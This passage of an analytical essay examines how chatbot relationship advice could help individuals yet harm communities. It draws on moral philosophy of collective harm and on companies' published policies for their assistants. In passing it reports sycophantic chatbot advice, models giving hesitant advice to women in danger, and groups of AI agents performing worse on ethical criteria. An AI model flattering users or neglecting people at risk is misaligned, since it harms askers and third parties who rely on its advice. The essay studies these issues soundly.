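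This matters for a whole society because isolation does the most harm among people with nobody to ask. In the earlier example with 100 people, helping 25 find a first confidant would probably be worth more than keeping the other 75 from losing their fourth. A chatbot could make many friendships slightly less close and still reduce isolation.

People in controlling relationships have particularly strong reasons to want a private adviser. A controlling husband may already have driven away the friends his wife would have asked, and those who remain may be his friends too. A chatbot can tell her at two in the morning that other husbands don't time their wives' trips to the shops, and can explain how to contact a refuge. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, just knowing she could leave might improve her position. But some men become more dangerous when their wives try to leave, and a husband who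 checks her phone may read the conversation. She also needs a chatbot that recognises the danger, and the models in van Nuenen's test gave hesitant advice about leaving even in such cases.

Chatbots can also help people prepare for a conversation instead of avoiding it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), a review by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, cites work suggesting that practising a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident when they have the real one. Denton and colleagues expect this to help anxious people in particular, and those who live where seeking mental-health care is stigmatised.

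A small controlled experiment also found an improvement in behaviour, which is better evidence of skill than confidence is. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2024) built a system that plays the other person in a conflict and suggests different ways to respond. Forty people learned about conflict resolution either by practising with the system or from lecture material on the same theory. Each then faced a live conflict, without AI, with a person working for the researchers. Those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive tactics, which tend to escalate a conflict, and about twice as many cooperative ones.

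The effect is large, and the study measured how people treated another person, which few chatbot studies do. But the opponent was a stranger playing a part, and the study did not check whether participants later quarrelled less with their partners. The system was also designed for teaching, whereas someone who asks an ordinary chatbot "What should I say to my sister?" usually gets a message they can send without any practice.

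Denton and colleagues argue that people who hand their interpersonal problems to AI may lose the skills that relationships need, and that people used to one-sided conversations may come to expect less give and take from one another, which would weaken norms of reciprocity. There is little evidence of such changes across a population, and the review mostly presents them as a risk. The same chatbot could strengthen or weaken relationships, depending on whether it helps people communicate or does it for them.

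It would help to know whether the people who gain differ from those who lose. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible difference and found that the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among participants with weaker social networks. This is mildly reassuring about isolated people, but the finding is again about flattery, so it doesn't show whether having a chatbot at all does them more good than harm.

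### What national data could show

Many governments and universities already collect relevant data. Time-use diaries record how long people spend with friends, surveys measure loneliness and trust, and public records count marriages and divorces. These sources could show whether people had fewer confidants in 2030 than in 2020, or trusted one another less.

These measures could also miss a good deal. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, satisfaction differed but time spent with others did not, so a time-use diary would have shown no difference. Divorce records leave out unmarried couples, and the separated wives in *Trapped in Purgatory?* counted as married in them. A survey of how many friends people have won't show whether they have stopped asking those friends for advice.

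The effects may also be too small to see. If a tenth of adults became 0.19 points less satisfied, as in the trial, the national average would fall by about 0.02 points. To detect that reliably by comparing two surveys, researchers would need about 40,000 people in each.

Even a clear national decline would not show that AI caused it. Chatbots spread while people were adjusting to remote work, rising housing costs and the aftermath of a pandemic, all of which affect how often friends meet. The dispute over divorce law shows how hard it is to separate the effects of changes that happen together, even with decades of records and 37 reforms made at different dates. Chatbots, like the MTV series, reached nearly every place at once, so researchers have even less to compare.

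It is also hard to tell from comparing individuals whether chatbots make people lonely, because loneliness can lead people to use chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and note that the direction of causation is unclear. Researchers could survey the same people for years, asking whom they last consulted about a relationship, to see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. They would still struggle to tell cause from effect for a man who lost his job, stopped seeing his colleagues and started talking to a chatbot in the same month.

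## Can advice that is good for each person harm everyone?

Bad advice harms people in an obvious way. It is less obvious that a chatbot could give every asker good advice and still leave them all worse off. The argument that it could goes like this:

1. Each answer serves the person who asks.
2. Some of the good things in relationships depend on how other people behave, or on people not all behaving alike.
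3. Together, the answers change how people behave in these ways.
4. No single answer makes a noticeable difference.
5. So everyone may end up worse off than under a different answer policy.

### Dropping a demanding friend

In an imaginary town, everyone has ten friends, one of whom is difficult at the moment. He rings at midnight, cancels plans and always needs a lift. Anyone who drops this friend gains 2 points of well-being, but her ten friends lose an average of 0.3 points each, or 3 in total. The dropped friend misses her, the other nine have to help him more, and all ten feel a little less sure that people will stand by them in a bad year.

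If one person does this, she gains 2 points and her friends may barely notice their losses. If everyone does it, each person gains 2 points but loses 0.3 for each of ten friends who do the same. Those losses add up to 3 points, so everyone ends up 1 point worse off.

| Share of the town who drop a friend | Those who do | Those who don't | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | +2 | −0.3 for her friends, 0 for the rest | about 0 |
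| 25% | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| Everyone | −1 | – | −1 |

At every stage, people who drop a friend are 2 points better off than people who don't, so a chatbot that recommends it gives each user good advice, whatever the rest of the town does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a certain choice, but everyone does worse if they all make it than if none of them do. The two families who shared a ranking of nannies were in the same position.

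Neither asking users whether the advice helped nor running an ordinary randomised trial would expose the problem. If researchers gave the advice to half of a small group of volunteers, that half would finish 2 points ahead of the other half, whether the rest of the town was keeping its friends or dropping them.

The harm doesn't depend on each answer's effect being too small to notice, but such small effects would help explain why the harm could continue. Someone who lost 3 points because of one person's decision would probably complain, but ten people who each lost 0.3 might not, and they would be unlikely to connect the loss with a chatbot.

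### What "aligned" could mean

AI developers call a system aligned when it acts according to people's intentions or values, but this doesn't specify whose. An obliging adviser does what the asker wants. A loyal adviser serves the asker's interests, even if the asker would prefer different advice. An impartial adviser gives weight to everyone its advice affects, including third parties.

A sycophantic adviser can harm people by helping them do what they want even when it is bad for them. If a woman wants to drop a friend whom she will badly miss, the adviser will help her do so, and she will regret it. Better advice would prevent this kind of harm. Because the advice was bad for her, this is not a case of individually good advice causing collective harm.

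The argument applies fully to an adviser that is loyal to the asker. Knowing her better would not help, because dropping the friend really is in her interests, unless she cares enough about her friends. If she minds their losses at least two thirds as much as equal losses of her own, their loss of 3 points counts as a loss of at least 2 to her, which cancels her gain. A loyal adviser that knew this would have no reason to recommend dropping the friend.

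An impartial adviser would weigh the asker's gain of 2 against her friends' loss of 3 and advise her to keep the friend. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would lose anything. Impartiality therefore removes the problem here, though each asker gives up the 2 points a loyal adviser would have gotten her.

Even impartial advice can harm everyone, because some harms appear only when enough people act. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, a weekly supper will survive as long as at least 60 households come. A free evening is worth 1 point to a household, and losing the supper would take 5 points from each. All 100 have been coming. When one household asks whether it can stay at home this week, an impartial adviser calculates that it will gain 1 point and nobody will lose anything, because the other 99 are enough to keep the supper going. The adviser makes the same calculation for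 every household that asks that afternoon. If they all stay at home, each gains 1 point from the free evening but loses 5 when the supper ends, for a net loss of 4.

Advice can also harm everyone by making people act alike. Suppose three adult sisters take turns calming their parents' quarrels. Each would be happier if she stopped, and any one of them could stop without harm because the other two would carry on. But if all three follow advice to stop, nobody is left to calm the parents. The best arrangement requires different advice for people in identical situations, which an adviser cannot work out by considering each sister separately. On a larger scale, if all couples try the same remedy, they cannot learn from each other how well the alternatives work.

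In the supper and sisters examples, each answer is harmless by itself and only the answer policy as a whole does damage, whereas each answer in the friend example was harmful once the adviser counted the effects on everybody. An adviser can therefore be impartial in every answer and still have a bad policy.

### The choice that nobody gets to make

*The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) describes such a trap using the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York. Travellers often flew, drove or took the bus in good weather and relied on the train in bad weather. Each choice was sensible for that journey, but no traveller was ever choosing whether the town should have a railway. Together, their choices did not bring in enough fares, and the service closed.

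Living Economics, an educational website, explains Kahn's point as a limit on what markets can offer. Shops and airlines give customers small choices, but only governments can put large ones to voters, and special interests or lack of foresight often keep them from doing so.

The people in the imaginary town also make only small choices. Each decides about one friend, and nobody asks whether they want to live in a place where people drop friends who become hard work. With a chatbot, however, the company makes that larger choice when it sets the answer policy, usually without consulting the people who will live with the result.

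### Parfit on small contributions to large harms

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked whether people act wrongly when each adds only a little to a great harm. He argued that people often excuse themselves through "mistakes in moral mathematics".

One mistake is to ignore effects because they are small. In one of Parfit's examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Those delays add up to 33 minutes, so if he saves ten minutes, others lose more than three times what he gains. When most people drive, everyone has a slow journey. This example has the same structure as the friend example, but the losses are spread more thinly.

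Ignoring small chances is another mistake. Parfit points out that a one-in-a-million risk matters when an engineer takes it every day with each of many reactor parts. The same applies to a widely used chatbot. By the lower of the earlier estimates, ChatGPT received about 25 million relationship questions a week in mid-2025. If one answer in a million needlessly ended a marriage, ChatGPT's advice would end about 25 marriages a week.

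People also make the mistake of crediting each contributor with an equal share of what a group achieves. Parfit imagines miners trapped underground and a lift that four people can raise by standing on a platform. If a fifth joins them and they save 100 miners, his equal share would be 20 lives, though he added nothing. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it took credit for every couple who reconciled after using its product.

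Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does serious harm usually gives somebody good reason to resent it. When an act slightly harms thousands of people, none of them has much of a grievance. He concluded that people should ask both whether their act does harm by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm others.

Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. He now held that the effects of individual acts, including small ones, are enough to judge right and wrong if we count them properly.

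### Kagan and Nefsky on acts that seem to make no difference

People have long disagreed about whether individual effects are enough. In the friend example they clearly are, because each act leaves others 3 points worse off. The question is harder when a single act seems to make no difference, like one household's absence from the supper.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends the view that we can judge such acts by their expected effects. In its main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total sold is an exact multiple of 25. In that case, the butcher would not have ordered the last crate without a given shopper's purchase, so her purchase leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. On average, she is responsible for one chicken, just as if the butcher had ordered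 a replacement for hers.

The same reasoning can save the village supper. Suppose a household does not know how many others will stay at home and treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. Its absence ends the supper only if exactly 40 others are also absent, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The village would lose 500 points if the supper ended, so staying at home brings an expected loss of 5 points and a gain of 1. An impartial adviser that reasoned this way would tell the household to go.

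Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. He imagines a shopper who learns from a phone call that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The 67th purchase cannot trigger an order, so there is no objection to it on these grounds. A household that knows the other 99 are coming to the supper is in the same position.

This is a problem for a chatbot that advises the whole village. If it relies on last month's attendance, it will confidently predict that one absence does no harm, and it will make the same prediction for each of the 100 absences. Better information about the past makes each answer look safer, but it doesn't help unless the chatbot also accounts for what it tells everyone else.

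In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects the reply from expected effects given by Kagan and others. One reason to doubt that reply is that real systems often have slack. A shop may throw away unsold chickens for weeks without changing its order, and friends may put up with many missed dinners before they stop inviting someone. Someone who knows there is a lot of slack can reasonably think her act is far less likely than average to be decisive.

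Kagan and the philosopher Julia Nefsky disagree about acts whose effects nobody could perceive. Kagan discusses a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. All the switches together cause agony, but the victim cannot tell whether one more or one fewer is on, so no single person seems to make the pain worse.

Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" would say no with no switches on and yes with all 1,000 on. Somewhere in between, one more switch must change the answer, even if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. That switch changes how the victim feels, so anybody who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

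In a social version, 1,000 residents of a town might say hello to strangers until a chatbot tells them, one by one, that they need not bother. A newcomer could not tell 1,000 friendly residents from 999, but she would call the town friendly when everyone says hello and unfriendly when no one does. On Kagan's view, at least one resident's silence must therefore change her impression.

Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan had dismissed these cases too quickly. The weak step is the inference from a change in what someone reports to a change in how she feels. If "friendly" has no sharp boundary, the newcomer may have to stop using the word somewhere, even though the town feels the same to her just before and just after. Kagan anticipates this objection and says that an immediate report of an experience is good evidence of what the experience is like. He adds that people can overlook a difference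 when they compare two neighbouring states directly but notice it when they compare each with a distant one.

In his blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends a position close to Kagan's. Either many acts each do a very small amount of harm, or a few acts trigger a large amount. The expected harm of one act is much the same in both cases, so we don't have to know which is true. This argument would not satisfy someone who thinks that a harm nobody can feel is no harm.

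In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) says the underlying question is what moral reasons individuals have when their acts matter only in combination. She proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that other considerations, such as the wrong of taking part in something harmful, can add to such an account but cannot replace it, because the individual first needs a reason to think that the act can do some good.

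### Why one system is different from a crowd

These philosophers were mainly asking what an individual in a crowd should do. A company that sets an answer policy doesn't have to settle their dispute, because its decision determines all the answers, so it can't claim that its choice makes no difference.

Parfit contrasts two invented cases. In "The Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In "The Harmless Torturers", each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

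A person who follows a chatbot's advice is like one of the Harmless Torturers, because she adds only a tiny amount to any one person's loss. The company that sets the chatbot's policy is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who makes every turn of the switch himself. The comparison is only about whether "it made no difference" is a good excuse. Unlike a torturer, the company may mean well, and its users decide for themselves whether to follow the advice.

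A single system also avoids a difficulty that Kagan raises about group duties. Even if a village has a duty to keep its supper going, a household may not know what that duty requires of it. The company does not have to work out its part in a collective decision. Individuals ask "What if everyone did that?" as a thought experiment, but the company asks it to predict what may happen if it releases a new version.

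One adviser can also solve problems that separate advisers cannot. Parfit describes situations in which two people each do what is best given the other's choice, but the result is only second best. For example, two estranged brothers each ask whether to go to a family reunion. It would be best if both went, second best if neither did, and bad if only one turned up. Separate advisers who assume that the other brother will stay away will both recommend staying at home, which is the right advice if he does. A system that advises both brothers could have a policy of encouraging both to go, though that will work only if both follow the advice.

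Competition between companies complicates this, because the companies can then face the same prisoner's dilemma that individuals did. Suppose four companies each advise a random quarter of the town where people drop demanding friends. If only one company recommends dropping friends and its users do so, they end at +1.25 and everyone else at −0.75. The company could truthfully advertise that its users are better off. If the other three copy it, everyone ends at −1.

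If a company had 90% of the town as users, the same advice would leave those users at −0.7, so it would harm them as well as other people. A dominant company therefore has more reason than a small one to care about the combined effect of its answers, if it can detect that effect.

### Objections to the premises

**Free choices can still leave everyone worse off.** A critic might say that if people drop their friends because they want to, they prefer a town with fewer friendships. This is a good objection when people would make the same choice knowing what everyone else would do. In the friend example they would not, because each person would be better off if nobody had dropped anybody. They were free to choose whether to drop their own friends, but nobody offered them that outcome.

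Part of the loss also falls on people who made no choice, such as the friend who answers more midnight calls because someone else stopped answering them. But freedom has value too, and some people might accept losing a point to be able to leave friendships without anyone's disapproval. A comparison that leaves out this value could justify pressuring people to stay in relationships that suit everyone except them.

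**Human advice has the same flaw.** Friends, columnists and self-help books also tell people that they owe nothing to a draining friend, and Kahn's travellers closed a railway without any adviser. This objection concerns the comparison with another answer policy, and it is right that the friend example would work just as well with a popular magazine instead of the chatbot. Nobody has shown that chatbots give more of this advice than people do.

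Still, someone who consults one of her ten friends is asking a person who would lose 0.3 points if she dropped the demanding one. That friend has a self-interested reason to say "He'd do the same for you", but the comment is also useful. A chatbot loses nothing, so it will mention the harm to others only if its training or instructions lead it to. And even if chatbots are no worse than human advisers, a company could avoid the harm by changing their answers, while no one has that kind of control over the advice of a million friends.

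The objection does rule out some accusations. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another post by Chappell, argues that collective harm counts against a moral theory only if it results from people successfully following the theory. If everyone else is determined to bring about a bad outcome and one person can't prevent it, a theory that permits her not to try is not at fault. Similarly, if 70 households have already given up on the village supper for other reasons, a chatbot does no harm by telling the next one to enjoy its evening instead. Someone who blames an answer policy has to show that the harm comes from people acting on the answers.

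One objection is that a harmful adviser was never aligned, so the argument applies only to badly designed systems. Whether this is right depends on the definition of "aligned". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several ideals that share the name. A chatbot that helps users drop their friends may count as aligned under "Task Reliability", which requires a system to do what people want it to do. The same chatbot would be misaligned under "Social Judiciousness", which rules out outputs that create or worsen undesirable trends in society.

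In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. If any harmful result is enough to show that a system was misaligned, we can use the word to explain every failure afterwards but not to predict any. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have seemed aligned at the time. If transformers later did great harm, it would be odd to conclude that the system had been misaligned all along. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge people by what they could have known when they acted.

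The objection can therefore justify keeping the word "aligned", but it doesn't make anyone safer. A company would still need to know whether its answers add up to harm, and it couldn't find out by checking them one at a time. Großmann's standard also gets more demanding as knowledge improves, so the first company to damage a village supper might have an excuse that the second would not.

**The gains may outweigh the losses.** The result of the friend example depends on invented numbers. If dropping a friend took 0.1 points from each of the ten others instead of 0.3, everyone could do it and end up 1 point ahead. At 0.2 points, they would break even. Nobody has measured these quantities for any kind of relationship advice, so the example shows how harm could arise but is no evidence that it does.

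Much good advice also benefits people outside the conversation. If a chatbot persuades a man to stop drinking, his family benefits too. When a woman leaves a violent husband, other wives may learn that leaving is possible. We therefore can't tell whether advice helps or harms others just from the premise that it changes how people behave towards each other.

Some advice has the opposite structure to the friend example. Suppose that when someone visits a lonely neighbour, the visitor loses 1 point and ten other people gain 0.3 each, because they worry less about her and expect similar kindness when they are old. A loyal adviser would tell each person not to visit. But if everyone made these visits, each would lose 1 point and gain 3, for a net gain of 2. So a policy of serving only the asker can also do harm by discouraging kindness, and that loss would be especially hard to notice because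 nothing would visibly go wrong.

### How researchers put the point in 2026

Several papers from 2026 make related arguments about AI in general but don't work through a case like this one. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what users like in the moment and gives too little weight to later consequences. They note that what benefits an individual can cause wider social harm, and say that developers should state whose welfare they are optimising and over what period.

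Solving one of these two problems may not solve the other. A chatbot that based its advice on the asker's interests over the next 20 years would avoid many of the harms Denton and colleagues describe, such as the loss of social skills. But it would still recommend dropping the friend if that remained in her interests for all 20 years.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, come closer to the argument. They say companies optimise for each user's satisfaction and at best audit the effects on society afterwards. Their examples of collective harm include polarisation and unequal treatment, as when a system challenges some groups of users more than others. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, with constraints on harm to others.

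Making that mode optional protects users from paternalism, but does little to solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the imaginary town, someone who chose a mode that told her to keep her demanding friend would give up 2 points, mostly for other people's benefit. People who chose the loyal adviser would gain from her decision without giving up any points themselves. Some people would choose the considerate mode anyway because they care about their friends, but they are the people who need it least.

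A similar difficulty affects "positive alignment", the term Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) use for building systems that actively support human flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, the team, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a system can satisfy a growing list of safety rules without helping people live well. To avoid imposing one idea of a good life, they would let users and communities decide what their systems should aim for. If individuals decide separately, each might reasonably choose a loyal adviser. A community that decided together could choose to keep its supper, but a majority could also use that power to hold someone in a role she wants to leave.

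Großmann makes the general claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts can form a group that behaves badly. He cites experiments in which AI systems interact with one another. In one, the agents' tendency to conform drew them to the opposite of their default opinions. In another, groups of agents that companies might use for business achieved their goals more effectively than a single agent but did worse on ethical criteria.

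These results support the idea that a group can behave differently from what its members' individual behaviour would suggest. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so putting them in groups may have revealed faults they already had. The agents were also machines talking to each other, whereas the people in the friend example hear advice separately and then affect one another through ordinary life, over months or years.

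The other three papers rely on argument and earlier research, much of it about individual users. Their strongest evidence on relationships includes the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which suggest harm to the other person in a quarrel. But if the person who asked for advice also regrets losing the friendship, the advice was bad for her too, and this is a case of ordinary bad advice. To test the argument, researchers would need to find advice that leaves the people who follow it better off than their neighbours, then compare communities where many people receive it with communities where few do.

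## What an adviser to millions could do differently

Suppose a woman types "My husband checks my phone. Should I leave?" She may be afraid of him, or he may have looked at her messages once after she had an affair, or they may check each other's phones. A friend would know which, but a chatbot has only those eight words to go on.

A company could choose its answer with everyone likely to send this message in mind, withhold a verdict, deliberately vary its answers, or encourage the woman to talk to people she knows. It could also combine these approaches, which protect different things and have different drawbacks.

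### Imagining everyone who might ask

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company uses the document in training, although Claude's answers may not always match it (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The full text, *Claude's Constitution*, includes an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and looks for the best way to respond to all of them. Anthropic argues that because so many people write to Claude, Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices.

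The main example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Claude should be more careful when someone asks for step-by-step instructions, because that person is more plainly asking for something harmful.

The same exercise works for advice as well as misuse. Suppose 1,000 women ask about the phone. Advice to talk things over does 50 points of harm to a woman whose husband is dangerous, and advice to leave does 5 points to a woman whose husband isn't. The chatbot could instead ask about safety before giving any advice. Asking does half a point of harm to every woman by taking up her time and trying her patience. It also misses a fifth of those in danger and leads the chatbot to tell a tenth of the others to leave. The table shows the total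 harm, using these invented figures.

| Answer policy | 100 women in danger | 20 women in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone to leave | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Tell everyone to talk to him | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Ask about safety first | 1,950 | 1,190 |

If 100 women are in danger, asking first does by far the least harm, even though advice to talk would have suited the other 900. If only 20 are in danger, telling everyone to talk does slightly less harm in total, but all of that harm falls on those 20 women. A company might reasonably have its chatbot ask first in both cases, starting its reply with something like "Are you ever afraid of him? Could he read this conversation?"

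The exercise covers the women who send the message but not their husbands. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic addresses third parties by comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude is meant to act for the user while giving some weight to everyone else's interests. The exercise also leaves out what would happen if all 1,000 women acted on the answer. A company would have to add that question to catch harms that appear only when many people do the same thing.

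In another passage, Anthropic writes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to help people reason well without making them too dependent on AI or making their views too similar. Claude may still share its opinions, and Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It offers no formula for balancing these aims when, for example, a woman asks whether to leave her husband.

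### Withholding the verdict

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that ChatGPT shouldn't directly answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should instead ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. It also said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI GPT-4o ilə vidalaşır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, later said that newer models would explain only neutral advantages and risks.

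OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar but more general idea: models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, which covers the version released on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that a model may take a particular perspective if a user asks for it, but not just because the user seems to want to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document yet. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give models little help with difficult cases.

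A chatbot that followed this approach might ask the woman when her husband started checking her phone, then list reasons to stay and reasons to leave. This leaves the decision to her. It also keeps the chatbot from giving everyone who asks the same mistaken verdict, which matters when it has heard only one side.

But withholding a verdict also influences what people do. Someone who gets no recommendation will often do nothing that night, which means staying with her partner. If a friend would have told her to leave, the chatbot has made staying more likely. A list of considerations can also mislead by putting "He may feel insecure" beside "He is monitoring you", as if the two had equal weight. And if every user gets such a list, they all learn to make decisions the same way, by privately weighing up what is best for themselves.

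A rule against verdicts does the most harm to women in danger. The models in van Nuenen's test already gave hesitant advice about leaving when the forum's commenters overwhelmingly urged it, and such a rule could make that advice more hesitant. A chatbot can avoid some of this harm by leaving the decision to the woman but still judging her husband's conduct. It could say "Whether you leave is up to you, but he has no right to monitor you, and if you're afraid of him, a helpline can help you plan." Anthropic requires Claude to provide at least basic safety information whenever someone's life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

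### Giving different answers on purpose

A chatbot could offer several views instead of withholding its own. It might tell the woman what a marriage counsellor, her grandmother and someone who had left a controlling husband would each say about the phone. That reduces the influence of any one view, and she may hear an argument that is new to her. But she may just pick the view she already held, and if she is frightened, a range of opinions is of little use to her.

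A chatbot could also adapt its answer to the woman's society. It could tell her who would probably get custody of the children, or whether a landlord would rent to a woman on her own. Adapting standards as well as facts is riskier, for example telling her not to mind her husband checking her phone because husbands in her country often do. Infobae reports that OpenAI wants its models' style to suit each user's language and culture. But under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), adapting to a place could override only the weakest kind of rule, except where the law required more. thezvi reports that the 2026 version leaves the group of principles containing this limit unchanged.

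More varied advice may also require different training. Developers train models using choices between candidate answers, and these choices can't reveal a preference for something that none of the candidates offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but developers won't learn this if every candidate is secular.

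The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or in whether they put security or self-expression first. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

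Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking a single model for four answers at once that represented "diverse values" worked better. The share of sets of four with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on these sets learned people's differing preferences better than models trained on ordinary answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used this method to create Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by people in the five countries.

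The survey covered uses such as travel and writing, so it is uncertain how much this method would change advice about marriage. The dataset also records which answers people like, but not what their spouses would prefer, and a woman may like an answer that keeps her in danger.

Deliberate variety also raises the question of whether it is fair to tell two women in the same situation different things. Suppose leaving would suit 55 of every 100 women whom a chatbot can't tell apart, and staying would suit the other 45. If it tells them all to leave, its advice suits 55. If it tells a random half to leave and the rest to stay, its advice suits 50 on average, five fewer than if it told them all to leave.

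Friends often give conflicting advice, but they don't knowingly give half the people who ask them the worse answer. Varying the advice is fair to both women if the evidence favours neither answer, and other people may learn from the results. But if one answer is clearly better, as when a husband is violent, nobody should get the other just for variety. Often the chatbot would do better to ask another question, which might reveal whether a woman is one of the 55.

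### Encouraging her to talk to people

A chatbot could ask the woman what her husband would say about the phone, which may correct a one-sided account. It could also suggest that she talk to her sister, who can offer a place to stay as well as an opinion.

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 so that it would detect when someone was treating it as a main source of emotional support and encourage them to contact real people and professionals. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses after the update, which also covered other sensitive mental-health conversations. These figures measure only ChatGPT's responses, so they don't show whether users contacted other people.

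Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage other sources of support, but warns against making this a rigid rule. It suggests a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. Users who only want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk.

If the husband is anxious because of an affair, the chatbot could help a lot by asking his wife for his side. If he controls her, she may hear his side every day, and the question may sound like another defence of him. He could punish her for what she says in couples counselling. If she confides in her sister, the sister might tell him, and if she texts from the phone he checks, he can read the messages himself. The chatbot should ask about safety before asking for his view. If she is afraid, it could suggest a domestic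 violence helpline and using a phone he can't access.

Suggesting a friend or counsellor is useless to people who have nobody to call and can't afford counselling, unless the chatbot also helps them itself. Companies also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI writes that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, but it also tracks whether users come back. A chatbot that is good at sending people to their friends might do worse on that measure.

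### Whose adviser is it?

Each of these approaches could give the woman who asked a worse answer for the sake of other people. Suppose a company fears that chatbots are ending too many marriages and trains its model to lean slightly towards staying. The woman then hears a weaker case for leaving because the company is worried about other couples. A lawyer who weakened her advice to keep the national divorce rate down would be betraying her client.

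People accept some advice that takes society into account. Doctors may refuse antibiotics for a mild infection partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, even if the patient would recover slightly faster with them. But the patient loses little, and the doctor can tell her the reason. A woman who stays with a dangerous husband because her AI adviser has a hidden bias toward keeping couples together could lose a great deal, and the company behind the adviser would probably not want to tell her about the bias.

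An adviser can consider other people without working against the person who asks. For example, a chatbot can remind a mother who is thinking of leaving her husband that their children will need time with both parents, if that's safe. This gives her more to consider, whereas leaving out a refuge's phone number because too many marriages are ending would take a choice away from her. Anthropic rules out misleading people through selective emphasis, and treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. In an explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

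Honesty limits what an adviser can do about collective harm. In the imaginary town where everyone had a demanding friend, an honest adviser could tell each person how much others would lose if she dropped her friend. But it couldn't pretend that she would be worse off without him, and some people would drop their friends anyway.

### Openness about the policy, and who should set it

A company can answer part of this objection by telling people its policy. A chatbot could say to the woman, "I don't tell people whether to leave a partner, but I can tell you what worries me here." She would then know to look elsewhere if she wanted a verdict. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised to be open with users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them, and Anthropic publishes its constitution.

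However, readers can't tell from general principles what a chatbot will say about the phone. A company could also publish typical answers to a hundred common relationship questions and update them with every new model. Few users would read them, but counsellors and refuge workers could see when the advice about controlling husbands changed. Knowing about a policy still isn't the same as agreeing to it, and the husband may never have used the product.

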